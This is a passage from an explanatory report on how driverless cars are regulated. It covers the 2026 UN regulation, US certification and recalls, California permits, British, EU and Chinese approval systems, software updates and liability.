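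The argument against waiting for stronger evidence is that delay also kills people. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled the effect of allowing driverless cars in the United States once they were 10 per cent safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. The earlier start saved more lives in most of their scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands over several decades. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. If driverless cars did a tenth of the driving and had a death rate 20 per cent lower than human drivers, they would save about 780 lives a year.

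That calculation assumes that regulators know the cars are 20 per cent safer, which would take about 11 billion miles of driving to establish. If the cars were 20 per cent more dangerous, the same policy would cause 780 more deaths a year. The case for an early start is much stronger when the measured improvement is large, as it now is for Waymo's injury crashes.

Instead of banning a fleet with a good average safety record, regulators can make the company correct a particular fault while the service continues, or keep its cars off one kind of road until the fault is fixed, as California did with Waymo and freeways. The harm caused by delay is a good reason not to demand perfection before the first trip, but it does not justify leaving a known fault uncorrected.

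### The UN regulation of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the work took roughly ten years. Like the MASS Code for ships, the rules set goals more than tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass marks.

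The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, quoted the January draft paragraph by paragraph. Under the draft, an automated system must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". It must not cause collisions, and it must obey local traffic rules. After a collision, it must stay where it is unless a road safety agent directs it to move. This rule would have barred the Cruise car in San Francisco from trying to pull over with a pedestrian underneath it.

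Most of the text concerns the manufacturer, which must have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from the first design until the vehicles are taken out of service. Authorities audit this system. Under draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the authorities or a testing firm they appoint would check, for example, which employees are responsible for safety and how the company trains them.

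The manufacturer must also write a safety case and have an independent reviewer examine it, though the draft did not specify whether the reviewer could be another department of the same company. The evidence must combine credible simulations with tests on tracks and real roads. Authorities may repeat some tests but don't have to. If a crash happened during road tests for approval, an SAE proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require the manufacturer to find the root cause and, if its system had contributed, to show that it had fixed the problem before approval.

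Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them and report serious events. The draft counted any injury that needed medical attention as serious, which carmakers said could include someone who bought a bandage at a pharmacy. Authorities would also like warnings before anyone is hurt. The European Commission has tested possible indicators on recordings of human driving that contain 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the distance to the vehicle ahead scored best, at 0.883. This means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. Most alarms would still be false because normal driving is far more common than crashes, so the indicator is better suited to watching trends across a fleet than to judging single events.

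Each vehicle must also carry a data recorder. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* recommends that the recorder log when the driving system switches on or off, when the car leaves its operating domain and how the system responds when it cannot continue. It would also store the vehicle's movements and sensor information during a collision. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group proposed in May 2026 that recording images be mandatory from seven seconds before the event to seven seconds after it. The later images matter because a car can do as much harm after an impact as during it.

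The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported the regulation but called the careful-driver standard unmeasurable. It wanted to rely on the absence of unreasonable risk until researchers can define the careful driver. That would hardly help, since unreasonable risk is no easier to measure. Its more serious warning was that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the regulation expects. If so, the first approvals will depend heavily on what manufacturers choose to show.

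Governments are still working on the gaps. The forum's experts produced a guidance document in November 2026, and Britain has pointed out that some requirements have no matching assessment method. Japan has raised the problem that investigators may be unable to reproduce an end-to-end system's mistake or trace its cause. A manufacturer that cannot find the cause of a crash will also struggle to show that it has fixed the problem.

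### One text under two treaties

Published dates for the regulation's entry into force differ because the forum adopted the same rules under two treaties, and the date depends on the treaty. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives an expected date of roughly a month after the vote, while an official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected January 2027.

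Under the 1958 Agreement, the text is UN Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) sent its formal notice to member countries on 30 July 2026. The regulation becomes law six months after that notice, on about 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the 62 members object, which would take 13 objections. More than half of the members voted in June, all in favour, so 13 objections are unlikely.

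After that date, a vehicle that one member country has approved can be sold in the others without further technical checks, as CTV News explains. But driverless vehicles still need national approval to use public roads, as electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports.

The United States, Canada and China belong to the 1998 Agreement instead, under which the text is Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The June vote established the regulation at once, but it binds nobody directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country then starts its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and a country that finds it cannot do so sends a written explanation. There is no common date for adoption, and countries do not have to accept each other's approvals. The one-month estimate fits neither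 treaty, but it is close to the date of the 30 July notice, which may explain the confusion.

### The United States: certify first, recall later

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, and the law requires these standards to be objective enough that manufacturers can test their own compliance. NHTSA checks some vehicles after they go on sale. No federal standard covers how well software drives, so a robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel and pedals can enter service without any federal official reading its safety case. In a 2025 proposal quoted in the carmakers' comments, NHTSA wrote that the "data, methods, and metrics" for such standards "do not yet exist".

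The law deals with bad driving mainly through recalls. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and fix it free of charge. If the manufacturer denies the defect, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, which the manufacturer can fight in court. The agency does not approve software before a company installs it, even when the software is the remedy for a recall. If the remedy fails, as may have happened with Waymo and school buses, NHTSA opens another inquiry.

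Cars without driver's controls face an extra obstacle because the standards were written for vehicles with a driver. The car brake standard, for example, requires a foot control. NHTSA can exempt a manufacturer from such rules, normally for no more than 2,500 vehicles a year, if it accepts that the vehicle is about as safe without the required equipment. In 2022 Zoox certified its vehicle as compliant without an exemption, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it could do so. The agency closed the inquiry in August 2025, when it exempted the vehicle for demonstrations and Zoox agreed to withdraw its claim of full compliance.

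Tesla has now taken the route that Zoox gave up, certifying that the Cybercab meets every applicable standard even though the car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit on 3 September 2026, the day the cars entered commercial service. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the audit covers 1,000 vehicles. The audit will examine the data behind Tesla's certification and how far the certification relied on Tesla deciding that certain standards do not apply.

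If a rule about a brake pedal does not apply to a car with no driver, Tesla can build any number of Cybercabs without an exemption. If the rule does apply, Tesla has certified cars that break it and would have to change them or seek an exemption. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a research project the agency ran because it was unclear how 81 federal standards apply to unusual designs. The audit covers only equipment and paperwork, so even a result entirely in Tesla's favor would not show that the Cybercab drives safely.

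Congress has tried since 2017 to pass a national law for driverless cars. The House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act that year, but the Senate did not. A 2026 bill of the same name would require companies to prepare a safety case and raise the limit on exempted vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000 a year. Senator Markey has proposed separate rules for remote agents. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and work zones. It is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

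### California's permits

States decide who may operate on their roads, and California requires more than most. Its DMV issues one permit for testing with a driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment. The state's utilities regulator separately decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. The DMV has introduced rules that require a company to drive 50,000 test miles at each testing stage before applying for the next permit, or 500,000 miles for heavy trucks.

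These distances are far too short to prove that a vehicle is safe. At the crash rate in Waymo's benchmark for Los Angeles, human drivers would have about 0.12 injury crashes in 50,000 miles, so almost any car would cover that distance without one. Ordinary trucks would also usually cover 500,000 miles without one. The thresholds keep out companies with hardly any experience, and they give officials a record of crashes and takeovers to study.

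California's stronger power is that its DMV can suspend or restrict a permit at short notice after issuing it, as it did with Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026. A company needs the DMV's approval before it extends its service to new places or conditions, but not for each ordinary software release.

### Britain, the European Union and China

These three have chosen to approve vehicles before the public uses them.

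Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The government must write safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for the roads to be safer overall than they would otherwise be. The second aim covers effects that comparing drivers would miss, such as extra traffic from empty taxis. Each authorised vehicle has a company responsible for how it drives. The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027 and is allowing pilot services before then.

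In the European Union, a national authority approves each vehicle type, usually with help from a testing firm. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and to show that the automated driving system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its life. The EU at first limited these approvals to small series, which for cars meant at most 1,500 of each type a year. It amended the rules in March 2026. Member states still decide where driverless vehicles may operate.

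China combines national vehicle rules with city permits for robotaxis. It published GB 44721, its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, on 30 July 2026. The standard will apply to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's delegate told the UN working group that the national rules build on the UN draft but add more detailed provisions, according to the same source. More detail should make compliance easier to check, but fixed tests also make it easier for developers to tune their software to pass.

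| Place | Who checks the evidence | When | After a software update |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | The manufacturer, then NHTSA | Mostly after deployment | No approval; a recall report if the update corrects a safety defect |
| California | The DMV, and the utilities regulator for passenger services | Before each permit, then through reports | Approval to widen the service, but not for routine releases |
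| Britain | The government | Before authorisation, then in use | The vehicle must still meet its authorisation, which the government can change or suspend |
| European Union | A national approval authority | Before approval, then through reports | Approval again if the change affects what the authority approved |
| China | The industry ministry and local authorities | Before sale or a local permit, then in use | Ministry approval to add or change automated driving functions |

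Prior approval is weakest when software is updated. Under a separate UN regulation on software updates, the manufacturer first judges whether a change affects the approval and, if it does, goes back to the authority. This works when the manufacturer understands what the change will do. Waymo released its August 2025 update without realising that it would make its cars pass school buses. A European company that made the same mistake might have decided in good faith that it did not need to go back to the authority.

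Requiring approval of every update would catch some of these errors but delay urgent fixes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands has proposed that authorities audit how a company develops and tests its AI instead of approving each new version of a model. Fixes would reach vehicles faster, but authorities would depend on in-service reports to discover faulty ones.

### Who is liable when no one is driving

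After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The test driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. When a car has no driver, prosecutors cannot charge one after a crash, and it is unclear whom to fine for a traffic offence. California has dealt with traffic offences by letting police send a notice of violation to the company, starting in July 2026.

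Under Britain's 2024 Act, a person sitting in a car that is driving itself cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, but can be for other matters, such as insurance. The company responsible for the car can be fined or lose its authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds safety information from them, and the penalties are heavier if someone later dies or is seriously injured as a result.

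Compensation is a separate matter. In Britain, under a 2018 law, the vehicle's insurer pays the victim first, then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to prove anything about the software. In Shenzhen, the first Chinese city with detailed legislation on this, the owner or operator of a fully driverless car that is at fault similarly pays first and may then claim from the manufacturer.

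In the United States, a victim usually has to show under state law that a company was negligent or that its product was defective. Finding someone to sue is easy with Waymo, which runs both the software and the service. It would be harder if one company built the car, another wrote the software and a private person owned it. Proving a software defect can require expensive experts. Widen and Koopman propose that courts hold the computer driver to the same duty of care as a human driver and hold the manufacturer liable for any breach. If a car ran a red light, for example, the victim would need to prove only that it did so, without having to show what caused the error.

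The European Union has made product liability claims easier to bring. Its new liability directive covers products that go on sale from 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that its own update introduces years after the sale. If the technical evidence is too complex for a victim to prove a defect, a court may presume that there was one.

Carmakers fear that American lawyers will use safety cases and incident analyses against the companies that wrote them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked NHTSA to stop courts from treating such documents as admissions. The concern is reasonable, because engineers who expect their doubts to be read out in court may stop writing them down, and a safety case without doubts is of little use. But the same documents may be the only way for an injured person to learn that the company knew about the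 fault.
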